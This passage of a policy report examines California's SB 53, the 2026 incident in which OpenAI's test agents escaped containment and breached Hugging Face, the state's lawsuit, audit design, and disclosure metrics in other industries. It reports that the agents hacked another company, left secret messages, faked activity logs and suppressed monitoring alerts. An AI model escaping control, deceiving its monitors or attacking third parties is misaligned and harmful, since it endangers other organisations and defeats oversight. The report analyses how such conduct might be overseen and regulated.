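It is also unclear whether the clause was legally binding. Nolan treats OpenAI's commitments as binding under California law in her February article but calls the *Preparedness Framework* voluntary in her July article. OpenAI's designated framework under SB 53 is now its *Frontier Governance Framework*. If that designation already applied in February, a breach of the *Preparedness Framework* would not by itself have violated the duty to comply. A false statement about the older document could still have been illegal, because the ban on misleading statements covers anything a developer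 says about how it manages catastrophic risk.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. No public SB 53 case over GPT-5.3-Codex appears to have followed, but this doesn't show that the state accepted OpenAI's reading. The state may have investigated and found no breach, decided the case was too weak, or never investigated.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, complained that OpenAI had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release. Under SB 53, OpenAI would have had to justify the change publicly if it had materially changed the framework by adding a condition about autonomy, but not if it had only explained what the framework already meant. A developer that keeps its wording ambiguous can therefore narrow a commitment on the day it releases a model by calling the change a clarification.

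### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a closed environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved about 700 agents, the latter figure according to International Business Times UK's *California sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The agents ran on the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased OpenAI model. SB 53 apparently did not require OpenAI to report the breach as a critical safety incident, because it injured nobody and happened during an evaluation.

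The breach reopened the February dispute. OpenAI was already treating GPT-5.6 as High in cybersecurity, and the agents reportedly worked independently for days. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, argued that the models therefore met the condition OpenAI had relied on in February, and asked where the safeguards were. OpenAI might answer that a test is not a large-scale internal deployment, although this test was large, with hundreds of agents working at once. If "deployment" excludes tests, the framework's misalignment safeguards would not apply at the stage when OpenAI knows least about a model.

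A more serious question was whether the models had reached "Critical", the level at which OpenAI had pledged to halt development. A model can meet the cybersecurity definition of that level by exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, or by carrying out a new kind of attack when given only a general goal.

| Part of the definition | For a Critical rating | Against, or unclear |
|---|---|---|
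| Unknown flaws "of all severity levels" | The agents exploited previously unknown flaws | These may not have included the most severe kind |
| Many well-defended systems | The agents got out of OpenAI's environment and into another company's | Two companies may not be "many" |
| A new attack on a well-defended target | The agents broke into an AI company | People can dispute whether the attack was new and how well defended the target was |
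| Only a general goal, with no human guidance | Nobody directed the attack | The agents already had a cyber test to complete |
| What a model can do | The agents ran on OpenAI's models | Hundreds of agents may achieve together what one could not |

Calvin and Johnston both thought the models appeared to meet the definition, though Johnston conceded that the phrase about severity left room for dispute. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, said that if the incident did not meet the threshold, OpenAI needed to explain much more about how the threshold worked.

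The case looks stronger under the definition's second route, because that route doesn't require many targets. But outsiders can't tell whether the incident meets it without knowing how OpenAI interprets "well-defended" and how it treats a group of agents. A rule that counted only what one agent could do alone would miss much of the danger this incident revealed.

OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether the models were Critical. It called the incident unprecedented and said it was conducting a review with outside advisers, overseen by its Safety and Security Committee. On 1 September it rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, the first of its models to receive that rating.

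That rating doesn't establish what the July models could do. In November, Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) still described the unreleased model only by OpenAI's phrase "even more capable pre-release model". If it was an early version of Astra, it may already have been Critical in July, or it may have become Critical only after further training. If it was a different model, the Astra rating reveals little about it.

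The date of a rating matters because the pledge to halt development depends on it. OpenAI had good reason to investigate first, since a hasty rating could have been wrong. But when a company decides both what "Critical" means and when to apply it, it can postpone the consequences without breaking any written promise. A framework could prevent this by requiring the company to treat a model as Critical once it has credible evidence that the model qualifies, until a review finds otherwise. OpenAI had taken much the same precaution when it rated GPT-5.3-Codex as High.

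### What California's lawsuit alleges

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The caption, the complaint's introduction and the main press accounts of its two claims do not cite SB 53.

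Bonta could still rely on SB 53 through California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful business practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones, and so lets the state pursue a breach of another statute. He could argue that OpenAI violated SB 53 and that this made its conduct unlawful under the competition law. The caption shows that SB 53 is not the case's main legal basis, but it does not by itself rule out this argument.

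The complaint's introduction calls two groups of OpenAI's safety statements misleading. The first, about oversight, includes assurances that OpenAI monitored its models robustly and strictly controlled its experimental tests. The second, about containment, includes the assurance that OpenAI tested models in environments secure enough to keep them from escaping and causing damage. The introduction paraphrases these statements without naming the documents they came from. It also alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with "its own internal policies", but doesn't identify those policies or mention the *Preparedness Framework*.

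Bonta alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's systems. He says OpenAI learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. If the state proves this, OpenAI will find it hard to defend a claim of constant oversight in the ordinary sense of the words. The case will also depend on what OpenAI published, because a statement that it "monitors" its tests would be easier to defend than one that it monitors them constantly.

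A developer can define the word "monitoring". According to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), METR has testified to Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test, or on instructions to restrain them. A company might honestly call an automated system that runs all day "constant oversight", while a reader might imagine a person watching.

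The law a case is brought under affects whose understanding of such a word counts. In a fraudulent-practices case under the competition law, the court asks whether a statement is likely to deceive the public, so a private definition would not protect a company if ordinary readers understood the words differently. In a case about compliance with a framework, the court would have to start from the company's own document. The public nuisance claim relies even less on the company's wording. According to International Business Times UK, California argues that the possible harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. A court could accept that argument even if OpenAI had followed its framework perfectly.

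The available remedies also differ. The state seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so one defendant would need 400 violations to owe $1 million, the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53. But the state also wants the court to order changes and take away profits from the alleged misconduct. Engadget reports that the suit would force OpenAI to implement monitoring systems and secure testing environments. Such an order could set a minimum standard for one company's safeguards, which SB 53 doesn't do for any company.

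OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab had identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He said that since the breach the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a way to identify agents that depart from its instructions. He told CBS News, in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, that OpenAI would continue to engage constructively with the attorney general's office. These replies are mostly about what OpenAI did after July, but the state's claim about misleading statements concerns what the company told the public earlier. OpenAI may answer that claim more directly in court.

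The two sides also disagree about how open OpenAI has been. Bonta accuses the company of stonewalling and says it answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. He also says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These were the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing what OpenAI counted as losing control. A developer with a broad definition and good monitoring could report more incidents than a more dangerous rival.

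Some of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI's voluntary disclosures. The Associated Press reports that the complaint cites OpenAI's discovery that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, and its later research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. The state is entitled to use such admissions, and the public benefits from knowing about them. But other developers may conclude that publishing less is safer, unless they also expect courts to punish them for concealment.

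All of the state's claims remain allegations. No court has ruled on whether OpenAI misled anyone, broke California law or created a public nuisance.

### Who could check compliance?

In both the February dispute and the July breach, outsiders had to argue from public documents, news reports and OpenAI's own account. Employees can help, because SB 53 protects those who work on the risk of critical safety incidents when they report violations to the attorney general. They may know whether a safeguard existed, but the attorney general still has to decide whether the framework required it.

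An independent auditor could look inside the company before anything went wrong. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required regular audits of large developers, but the legislature removed that requirement before passing the bill. The final act doesn't require an outsider to check whether developers have followed their frameworks.

An auditor can check whether a company kept its promises, or whether those promises were good enough. Both checks are useful, but readers can easily mistake passing the first for passing the second.

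| Promise | Question for an audit of compliance | Question for an audit of adequacy |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators get "appropriate" time | Did they get the time the company considered appropriate? | Was that long enough to find serious problems? |
| A model answers fewer than one in 20 restricted questions | Did it stay below the limit? | Is the limit low enough, given that users can reword a question? |
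| A High cyber rating brings misalignment safeguards | Did the company have the safeguards its framework called for? | Would they catch a model that was trying to evade them? |
| The company tests models in a secure environment | Did staff follow the company's security procedures? | Could the most capable model get out? |

In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promised to commission a review, roughly once a year, of whether it had followed the policy's main procedures. It specified that the review would cover procedure, not substantive outcomes. Such a review could have found a missed deadline, but it would not have assessed whether Anthropic's definition of acceptable risk was too generous.

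Even an auditor checking compliance has to interpret the framework. If one had examined OpenAI in February 2026, its verdict on GPT-5.3-Codex would have depended on whether it accepted the condition about long-range autonomy. The most useful finding might have been that the clause was too unclear to audit. Vague wording mostly protects developers at present, but it would become a burden to them if auditors had to report such clauses and developers had to rewrite them before their next release.

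Whether an audit under a law such as Illinois's SB 315 reassures the public should depend on what the auditor has to check. An auditor who checks only whether a developer kept its own promises doesn't need a shared safety standard, so this kind of audit is feasible now. But a developer with modest promises would find it easier to pass than one with ambitious promises, and could then advertise the result.

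An auditor needs a standard from outside the company to judge whether its safety practices are adequate. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify developers. A certifying body could apply the same safety standard to several companies, so readers could at least compare the companies it had certified. Developers would have a reason to take part because certification would give them a defence against some lawsuits over injuries.

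It could also protect a developer whose certifier had been too lenient. If developers chose and paid their certifiers, the certifiers might compete for business by making their standards easy to meet. The state would need to review the standards and withdraw approval from weak certifiers, which requires some of the expertise lawmakers hoped to get from the private sector.

Under the 2025 text of AB 1405, AI auditors would have to enrol with the state, their conflicts of interest would be restricted, and people could report their misconduct. These rules would make it harder for a developer to hire an auditor biased in its favour. But an honest auditor who had to check a developer only against its own framework would still have to pass one that promised very little, as long as it kept those promises.

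## What do legal definitions in AI rules catch and miss?

Lawmakers can respond to frameworks that promise very little by defining the important terms in the law. SB 53 does this for the accidents that developers must report to the state. The Hugging Face breach was the first big public test of that definition, and California decided that the breach fell outside it.

### How the definition of an incident shrank

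SB 53 requires every frontier developer, not only the large ones, to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must also alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

*SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection written two days before the bill's final passage, lists four kinds of incident. The committee had also analysed the bill in July 2025, when the definition was wider.

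| Kind of incident | July 2025 draft | September 2025 text |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Any unauthorised access, modification or theft | Only if it "results in death or bodily injury" |
| Catastrophic risk | Harm from a risk of more than 100 casualties or $1 billion in damage | Harm from a risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage |
| Loss of control | Causes death, injury or "damage to rights in money or property" | Causes "death or bodily injury" |
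| Deception | A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this | The same, but only if it "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" |

The September analysis describes the change as reducing some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm", and lists it among several amendments that addressed opponents' concerns. San Francisco Public Press dates the change on model weights to 5 September, eight days before the Senate's final vote. It asked the staff of Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, who had made the individual edits and why, but they said they were unable to answer.

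Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, told the newspaper that stolen weights matter even before anyone gets hurt, because a thief with full control of a model can train away its safeguards. Under the final text, a developer whose weights were stolen would not have to report the theft under the first category until it led to an injury. If nobody traced a later attack back to the stolen model, the developer might never have to report it.

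Lawmakers widened the definition of a catastrophe by halving the number of casualties required, but they also narrowed it to cover only harm from a single incident. The July draft had covered harm from a single "incident, scheme, or course of conduct". If a model broke into 40 companies and did $30 million of damage at each, the attacks could have counted under the July wording as one course of conduct that did $1.2 billion of damage. Under the final wording, the developer could argue that they were 40 separate incidents, each far too small to qualify.

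A reasonable argument for requiring actual harm is that it gives developers a clear rule. Outsiders can usually establish whether somebody died, but people can argue for months about whether an event increased a risk. The drawback is that the state may first hear about a dangerous weakness after it has hurt someone.

### Why California did not count the Hugging Face breach

At an Assembly hearing on 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

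Three of the four categories support that conclusion. The agents carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded their developer's control, which are two of the law's routes to catastrophe. But the breach lacked the scale, since it injured nobody and there is no sign that it caused anything close to $1 billion in damage.

The deception category is harder to rule out. According to Mission Local, METR's independent investigation found that the agents left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs, which sounds like a model deceiving its developer to subvert monitoring. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the exclusion covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI designed its test to measure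 hacking, not deception.

If the exclusion doesn't apply, the developer has to judge whether the faked logs demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". One could argue that they did, since agents that can hide an attack on one company might hide a much worse one, or that they didn't, since these agents were only trying to get the answers to a test. Although the definition is statutory, it doesn't say how large an increase is material, so the developer is the first to interpret the term when it decides whether to report.

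The deception category is easy to overlook. *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (Assembly Select Committee on Cybersecurity and Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026), the background paper for the August hearing, summarises the duty as covering incidents that cause death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage, and doesn't mention deception. Snow may have considered that category and rejected it, but his office's public explanations don't show this.

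Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047, his vetoed bill, would have covered the breach. He told KQED that SB 53 was still a strong law, and that he had worked with the governor to produce a bill the governor would sign. A spokesperson for Governor Newsom replied to critics that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

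The act requires the Department of Technology to make yearly recommendations on the terms that decide who is regulated, but not on "critical safety incident". The legislature can still change that definition, but the act doesn't require anyone to review it.

Mission Local reports that, besides the breach, SB 53 failed to cover incidents at Anthropic and Meta, and one in May in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website. The public learned about the May incident from Reuters. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature an annual summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. If that summary listed none, lawmakers couldn't tell whether AI agents had stayed under control or had escaped repeatedly without injuring anyone.

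A breach can be serious enough for a lawsuit even if it is too minor to report. California called the attack "entirely foreseeable" when it sued OpenAI in November, according to the L.A. Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

### The same breach under other rules

OpenAI publicly linked the attack to its own models on 21 July 2026, so it must have known of their involvement by then. The table counts from that date to give the latest possible deadlines for a first report. If OpenAI knew earlier, the deadlines would be earlier.

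| Rule | Closest category | Would it require a report? | Latest deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, as enacted | Deception that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | The state says no | 5 August, if it applied |
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | Loss of control that damages rights in money or property | Probably | 5 August |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | Probably | 26 July |
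| RAISE Act, as first passed | Evidence of an increased risk of critical harm | Probably | 24 July |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Depends on how closely it follows California's definition | Doubtful | 24 July, if it applied |

The July draft of SB 53 set no minimum for damage to money or property. Hugging Face had to investigate the intrusion and secure its systems, which costs money. OpenAI could have argued, however, that such costs were not damage to "rights".

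Kodama and Chen explain that the EU Code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. They have two days for a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The five-day category includes theft of a model's weights, even if nobody is hurt. OpenAI has signed the Code, and one of the models involved was already on the market, so the company would have struggled to argue that the breach concerned only an experiment. It could still have disputed the word "serious", but the agents had used stolen credentials to break into another company's production systems.

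However, the Commission could not enforce the duty until 2 August. The public would not necessarily know if OpenAI sent a report in July, because signatories report to the AI Office.

New York's law takes effect in January 2027, so neither version would have applied in July 2026. The bill the legislature first passed covered events that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", as San Francisco Public Press quotes it. These could include a model acting without a user's request or escaping human control. Agents that broke out of a test and attacked another company would seem to qualify. But New York then rewrote the act to follow SB 53 closely. If it also copied California's definition of an incident, it would require a report within 72 hours instead of 15 days, but might miss the same events that California's law does.

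### OpenAI asks for a wider law

On 21 August, eleven days after the hearing, OpenAI called on California to amend SB 53. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, it was the first major AI company to do so and had lobbied against the bill a year earlier.

OpenAI wanted California law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for "potential serious incidents". According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI defined these as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development, to stop models from getting around a developer's internal controls.

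The definition fits the Hugging Face breach well, and it doesn't require anyone to be hurt. The word "could" might extend it to attacks that fail. But it requires a threat to both a third party's security and its confidential information. It might therefore not cover agents that took over a public website without reaching private data, or agents that disabled their own developer's alarms but stayed within the developer's systems.

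The wording quoted in the press also covers only monitoring. If California adopted just that wording, OpenAI would have to monitor for the next breach but would not necessarily have to report it to the state. To require both, a legislature would need to use the new definition in the reporting duty as well.

OpenAI may have had commercial reasons for its proposal. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said the extra staff and technology would burden smaller developers and could protect established ones from competition. He added that the safeguards might be needed anyway. A year earlier, OpenAI had warned Newsom that young companies often couldn't absorb the cost of rules meant for large ones.

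### When the employer decides whether the law applies

California officials knew what had happened at Hugging Face and concluded that it fell outside the definition. New York City's experience with hiring software shows a different failure, in which outsiders lack the facts to apply the definition.

Local Law 144, which New York City began to enforce in July 2023, covers automated employment decision tools. An employer that uses one to screen candidates must have an independent auditor test it for racial and gender bias every year, publish a summary of the results and notify applicants.

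The law defines such a tool as one that uses methods such as machine learning or statistical modelling to produce a score, classification or recommendation, and "substantially" assists or replaces human discretion. Under a later rule from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, a tool meets that last condition if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

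Suppose an employer gives a software score 40% of the weight in its hiring decision, an interview 40% and references 20%. The score doesn't outweigh the interview, so the employer needs no audit unless it uses the score to overrule other findings. If it raises the score's weight to 41% and lowers the interview's to 39%, it needs an audit. Applicants see the same job advertisement in both cases. Many employers don't assign exact weights, so they have to judge which criterion matters most, and they have a reason to choose the answer that avoids an audit.

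In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tried to find out how many employers were following the law. Their 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and recorded what a job applicant would find. Only 18 had posted an audit, and 13 had posted the notice to applicants.

Outsiders don't know how many of the 391 employers the law covers, so they can't calculate a compliance rate, and the study rightly doesn't conclude that 95% broke the law. An employer without a posted audit might use no such software, or might use it in a way that the definition doesn't cover. It might also have posted the audit where the students couldn't find it, or have ignored the law. If a tenth of the 391 used a covered tool, the 18 audits would mean that nearly half of those employers complied. If half of the 391 used one, only about 9% would have complied. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null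 compliance", meaning that the absence of a report proves neither compliance nor a breach.

The audits that employers posted may give too favourable a picture. Nearly all reported scores above 0.8 on the law's main measure of bias, and 0.8 is a common rule-of-thumb threshold for fair treatment in American employment cases. The tools may have been mostly fair, but an employer with a bad result could also decide, on its own or on its lawyers' advice, that the law didn't cover its tool, and leave the audit unposted.

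A regulator with investigative powers could in principle find out. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city department had enforced the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department also relied on complaints, but three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 helpline never reached the department. Applicants may not know that software scored them, which makes it hard for them to complain.

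The comptroller's 17 cases were only potential breaches. They suggest that the department had not looked hard enough, but they don't show that most employers that disclosed nothing were breaking the law.

### Two failures that need different repairs

A wider definition would have made the Hugging Face breach reportable. It would do much less for Local Law 144, because an employer could still wrongly decide that its tool was exempt without anyone outside knowing. Inspectors could look for such mistakes by checking every employer's hiring process, but in California they would have had to accept that a harmless escape didn't count under the existing definition.

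SB 53 is vulnerable to both failures. Its injury requirement excludes many dangerous events, and developers are the first to decide whether an event that nobody else has seen meets the definition. The victim of the Hugging Face breach detected the attack and announced it. If an agent had escaped and been caught inside OpenAI, the state would have depended entirely on OpenAI's reading of the law. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), ARI, an American advocacy group, expects enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

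At a hearing in late October, California lawmaker Bauer-Kahan promised a comprehensive package of bills for the next session (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, says the state will need to ensure that government gets enough information about serious incidents.

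### Wider triggers and near misses

The simplest repair would be to restore the July 2025 wording on weights and property. Developers would then have to report stolen weights even if nobody had used them yet. But without a minimum amount of damage, the duty could also cover incidents too minor for an emergency office, such as a model deleting a customer's spreadsheet. A more precise trigger would be a model gaining unauthorised access to somebody else's computer system. The victim could often confirm the access, and nobody would have to estimate the risk of a catastrophe.

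A near-miss rule would also cover an agent that escaped from its test environment but did no harm outside it. Such events are valuable because they reveal the same weakness as a disaster without the damage. METR's president, Chris Painter, urged companies and the federal government to share more about unwanted agent behaviour when he testified to the Senate in September (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

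The usual objection is that officials would get more reports than they could handle. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2011) models this problem for banks, which must report payments that might involve money laundering. In the model, if the fine for missing a criminal is too high, banks report payments they barely suspect, and investigators can no longer tell which reports matter.

The danger of too many reports is probably smaller in AI for now. San Francisco Public Press counted only five Bay Area companies that SB 53 covered when it passed. OpenAI has reportedly admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If all five companies reported that many cases, the state would receive about 400, which a small expert team could read. But the rule would have to define a case. About 1,200 agents used the secret message board before the Hugging Face attack, and a developer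 could report them as one incident or as 1,200. Automated monitors could also produce thousands of false alarms, so the state would need a short form for minor events and staff who knew which ones to pursue.

Developers would also worry about supplying evidence against themselves. American aviation partly addresses this problem by letting pilots report near misses confidentially to NASA. The aviation regulator also generally waives penalties for accidental violations that pilots report promptly. Similar protections might bring in more reports from AI developers, but they could also shield a developer that had been careless for months, so they would need to exclude reckless conduct and any incident that harmed an outsider.

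### Recording why a rule does not apply

A developer that reports an incident to California must already state why it qualifies. The law could also require developers to record why an event does not qualify and keep that record for state inspection. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to explain after the Hugging Face breach why agents that faked their logs did not demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, and an official who disagreed could have responded to its reasoning.

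The EU AI Act uses this approach for some other systems. If a provider decides that a system on the act's list of high-risk uses is not in fact high-risk, it must document its reasoning before selling the system and show the document to national authorities on request.

New York City could in effect add comply or explain to Local Law 144 by asking larger employers to post either a bias audit or a signed statement that they use no covered tool. The public could then see which of the 373 employers without a posted audit claim to use no covered tool, and the city could punish false statements.

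Most of those statements would be boilerplate, and thousands of employers that use no such software would have to write one. In California, somebody would also have to decide which events needed a record. Otherwise, developers could avoid the duty by never treating an event as a possible incident. The law could use a broad, factual test, such as any unplanned connection from a test environment to the internet. Developers would then have to write up many harmless mistakes, though a paragraph would be enough for most.

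### Letting a regulator update the definition

A regulator with power to revise the definition of "critical safety incident" could have acted within weeks of the breach instead of waiting for the next legislative session. SB 53 never gave a regulator this power. The July 2025 draft would have let the attorney general revise which developers the law covered, but not which incidents, and the final act replaced that authority with recommendations to the legislature.

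If a regulator could change the definition, developers' duties would be less predictable, and they might have to rebuild their monitoring after each change. Developers could also sue if they thought the regulator had exceeded its authority. The legislature could limit both problems by setting the definition's purpose in the statute and requiring notice before most changes.

A regulator would not necessarily widen a definition. New York City's department had the power to interpret Local Law 144, and its own rule let an employer give a software score as much weight as an interview without needing an audit.

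## Do standardised metrics change what firms report and do?

A lawmaker who doesn't trust firms or regulators to interpret a word can instead require firms to report a number and prescribe how to calculate it. Mine owners, manufacturers, employers and restaurants have had to publish numbers about their conduct, and economists have tried to measure the effects. Firms usually improved the number, but it is less certain whether they also improved what it was supposed to measure.

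### Mine safety records that were already public

In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded by adding a section on mine safety to the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mainly about banks. Companies registered with the SEC had to include their mines' safety records in their quarterly and annual reports, including serious violations, proposed penalties and deaths. They also had to announce any imminent danger order, one of the most serious notices an inspector can issue, within four business days. The rule has no materiality test, so a company can't leave out a violation on the grounds that investors won't care.

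The federal mine safety agency already published these records on its website, usually within 24 hours of an inspection. But few people visited the site, and it was hard to tell which company ultimately owned each mine. The new rule put each owner's combined records in a document that investors already read.

*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compared about 2,700 mines covered by the rule with about 23,500 mines whose owners were not registered with the SEC. Both groups had the same inspectors and safety laws, so the uncovered mines give an idea of what would have happened without the rule. The covered mines had 11% fewer citations per inspection hour and 13% fewer serious injuries relative to the uncovered mines.

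Minor citations fell along with serious ones. They would have risen if inspectors had gone easier on covered mines by recording serious violations as minor ones, which companies didn't have to report. Listed and private companies also responded alike after a similar disaster in 2006 led to a law that applied to every mine, which suggests that the later disaster didn't itself put more pressure on listed companies.

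The extra safety lowered productivity at covered coal mines, which produced 7.1% less coal per hour of work than they otherwise would have. Christensen and colleagues estimate that this raised labour costs by about 0.9% of revenue. The journal version, *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (2017), also reports fewer citations and injuries and lower productivity.

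Investors probably supplied some of the pressure. Before the rule, share prices barely moved in the five days after an inspector issued an imminent danger order. Once companies had to announce the orders themselves, their shares fell 0.7% on average, though that estimate is not very precise. Mutual funds also reduced their holdings in quarters with such announcements, especially funds that promised socially responsible investment.

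### Carbon emissions and pay

Since 2013, the UK has required its listed companies to disclose their total greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. They must also disclose the ratio of emissions to a measure of activity, such as sales, so that a company can't present a fall in production as an environmental improvement.

*The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) compared 24 of these companies with 104 listed companies elsewhere in the EU, using data from 2009 to 2018. The British companies cut emissions from their European plants by about 8% relative to the others, with no significant change in their gross margins. As with the mines, anyone could already look up the data, in this case each plant's emissions in the register of the EU's carbon market.

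Downar and colleagues measured the change using that register, which relies on accredited outside verifiers, so a company couldn't have produced the 8% fall just by changing how it calculated the figure in its annual report. But it could have closed an on-site generator and bought electricity instead, which would move some of the emissions to the power company, or moved production outside Europe, where the register doesn't apply.

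The studies all found that emissions fell, but the size of the effect is uncertain. An earlier draft by Downar and colleagues (2020) put the fall at 14% to 18% and the rise in production costs at 9%. Jouvenot and Krueger (2019), in *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure*, studied the same rule with different data and estimated a 16% fall.

The British rule was also less standardised than it sounds, because it let firms choose their calculation method. It asked for "robust and accepted methods" and recommended a widely recognised standard. That may have been enough because carbon dioxide is a physical quantity and scientists had already agreed on how to convert other gases into its equivalent. A developer asked to use robust and accepted methods to measure "loss of control" would have much less guidance.

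Since 2018, British employers with at least 250 employees have had to publish the mean and median gap between men's and women's pay on their websites and on a government portal, as the American Economic Association explains. In *Pay transparency and gender equality*, Blundell, Duchini and colleagues (2025) compared employers of different sizes before and after the rule began. They estimated that the rule closed 19% of the gap, which would reduce a 10% gap to about 8.1%.

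Employers narrowed the pay gap by slowing the growth of men's pay rather than raising women's. That counts as success if the aim was equal pay, but it may disappoint women who hoped the rule would bring them a raise. Because the metric is the difference between men's and women's pay, an employer can improve it by changing either one, and will probably choose the cheaper option.

### Do restaurant grades prevent illness?

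In January 1998 Los Angeles County began giving restaurants an A, B or C card based on their hygiene inspections, and most cities in the county soon required restaurants to display it in the window. Inspectors had scored restaurants for years, but customers hadn't seen the results.

Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that restaurant grade cards in Los Angeles raised inspection scores by about 5%. A restaurant with an A earned about 5% more than it would have with a B, so owners had a reason to improve their scores. They compared hospital admissions in Los Angeles with those in the rest of California, and estimated that the cards reduced admissions for foodborne illness by 20%.

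That last result became one of the best-known arguments for simple disclosure, but it may be wrong. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found that it did not hold up with better data and methods. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit southern California before grading began, so illness in Los Angeles would have fallen as the outbreak faded, with or without the grade cards. The working paper, *The False Promise of Simple Information Disclosure*, extended the hospital data to cover 1983 to 2009.

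Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion in their reply, but reported that the fall was not significant when they compared Los Angeles with the rest of southern California. Those neighbouring counties are the most natural comparison because the outbreak affected them too. Restaurants there may also have become cleaner, perhaps because chains applied the same procedures everywhere, in which case the comparison would hide a real benefit. But the current evidence that the cards prevented hospital admissions is weak.

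The evidence on grades is much clearer. According to the Transparency Policy Project, the share of restaurants with an A rose from 58% at the start to 83% in 2003. Some of this rise may reflect lenient scoring, since an inspector who turns an 89 into a 90 improves a restaurant's grade without any change in its kitchen. Christensen and colleagues note that inspectors became more likely to give scores just above a grade boundary once they knew customers would see the grades.

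In Los Angeles County, hygiene improved almost as much in cities where displaying the grade was still voluntary as in cities where it was mandatory, although restaurants in the voluntary cities may have expected the requirement to reach them soon. In Maricopa County, Arizona, where grades were also voluntary, *Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2016) found that only 58% of inspections led to a grade posted online. A common scale is therefore not always enough to make firms disclose, although the theory of unraveling suggests it should be.

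### Hospitals that chose healthier patients

A metric can also make conduct worse. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began to publish death rates for heart bypass surgery so that patients could avoid bad hospitals and surgeons. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove et al., 2003) compared elderly heart patients in those two states with similar patients elsewhere. After the death rates were published, surgeons in the two states operated on healthier patients. Patients were better matched with hospitals, but costs rose and sicker patients had worse health outcomes.

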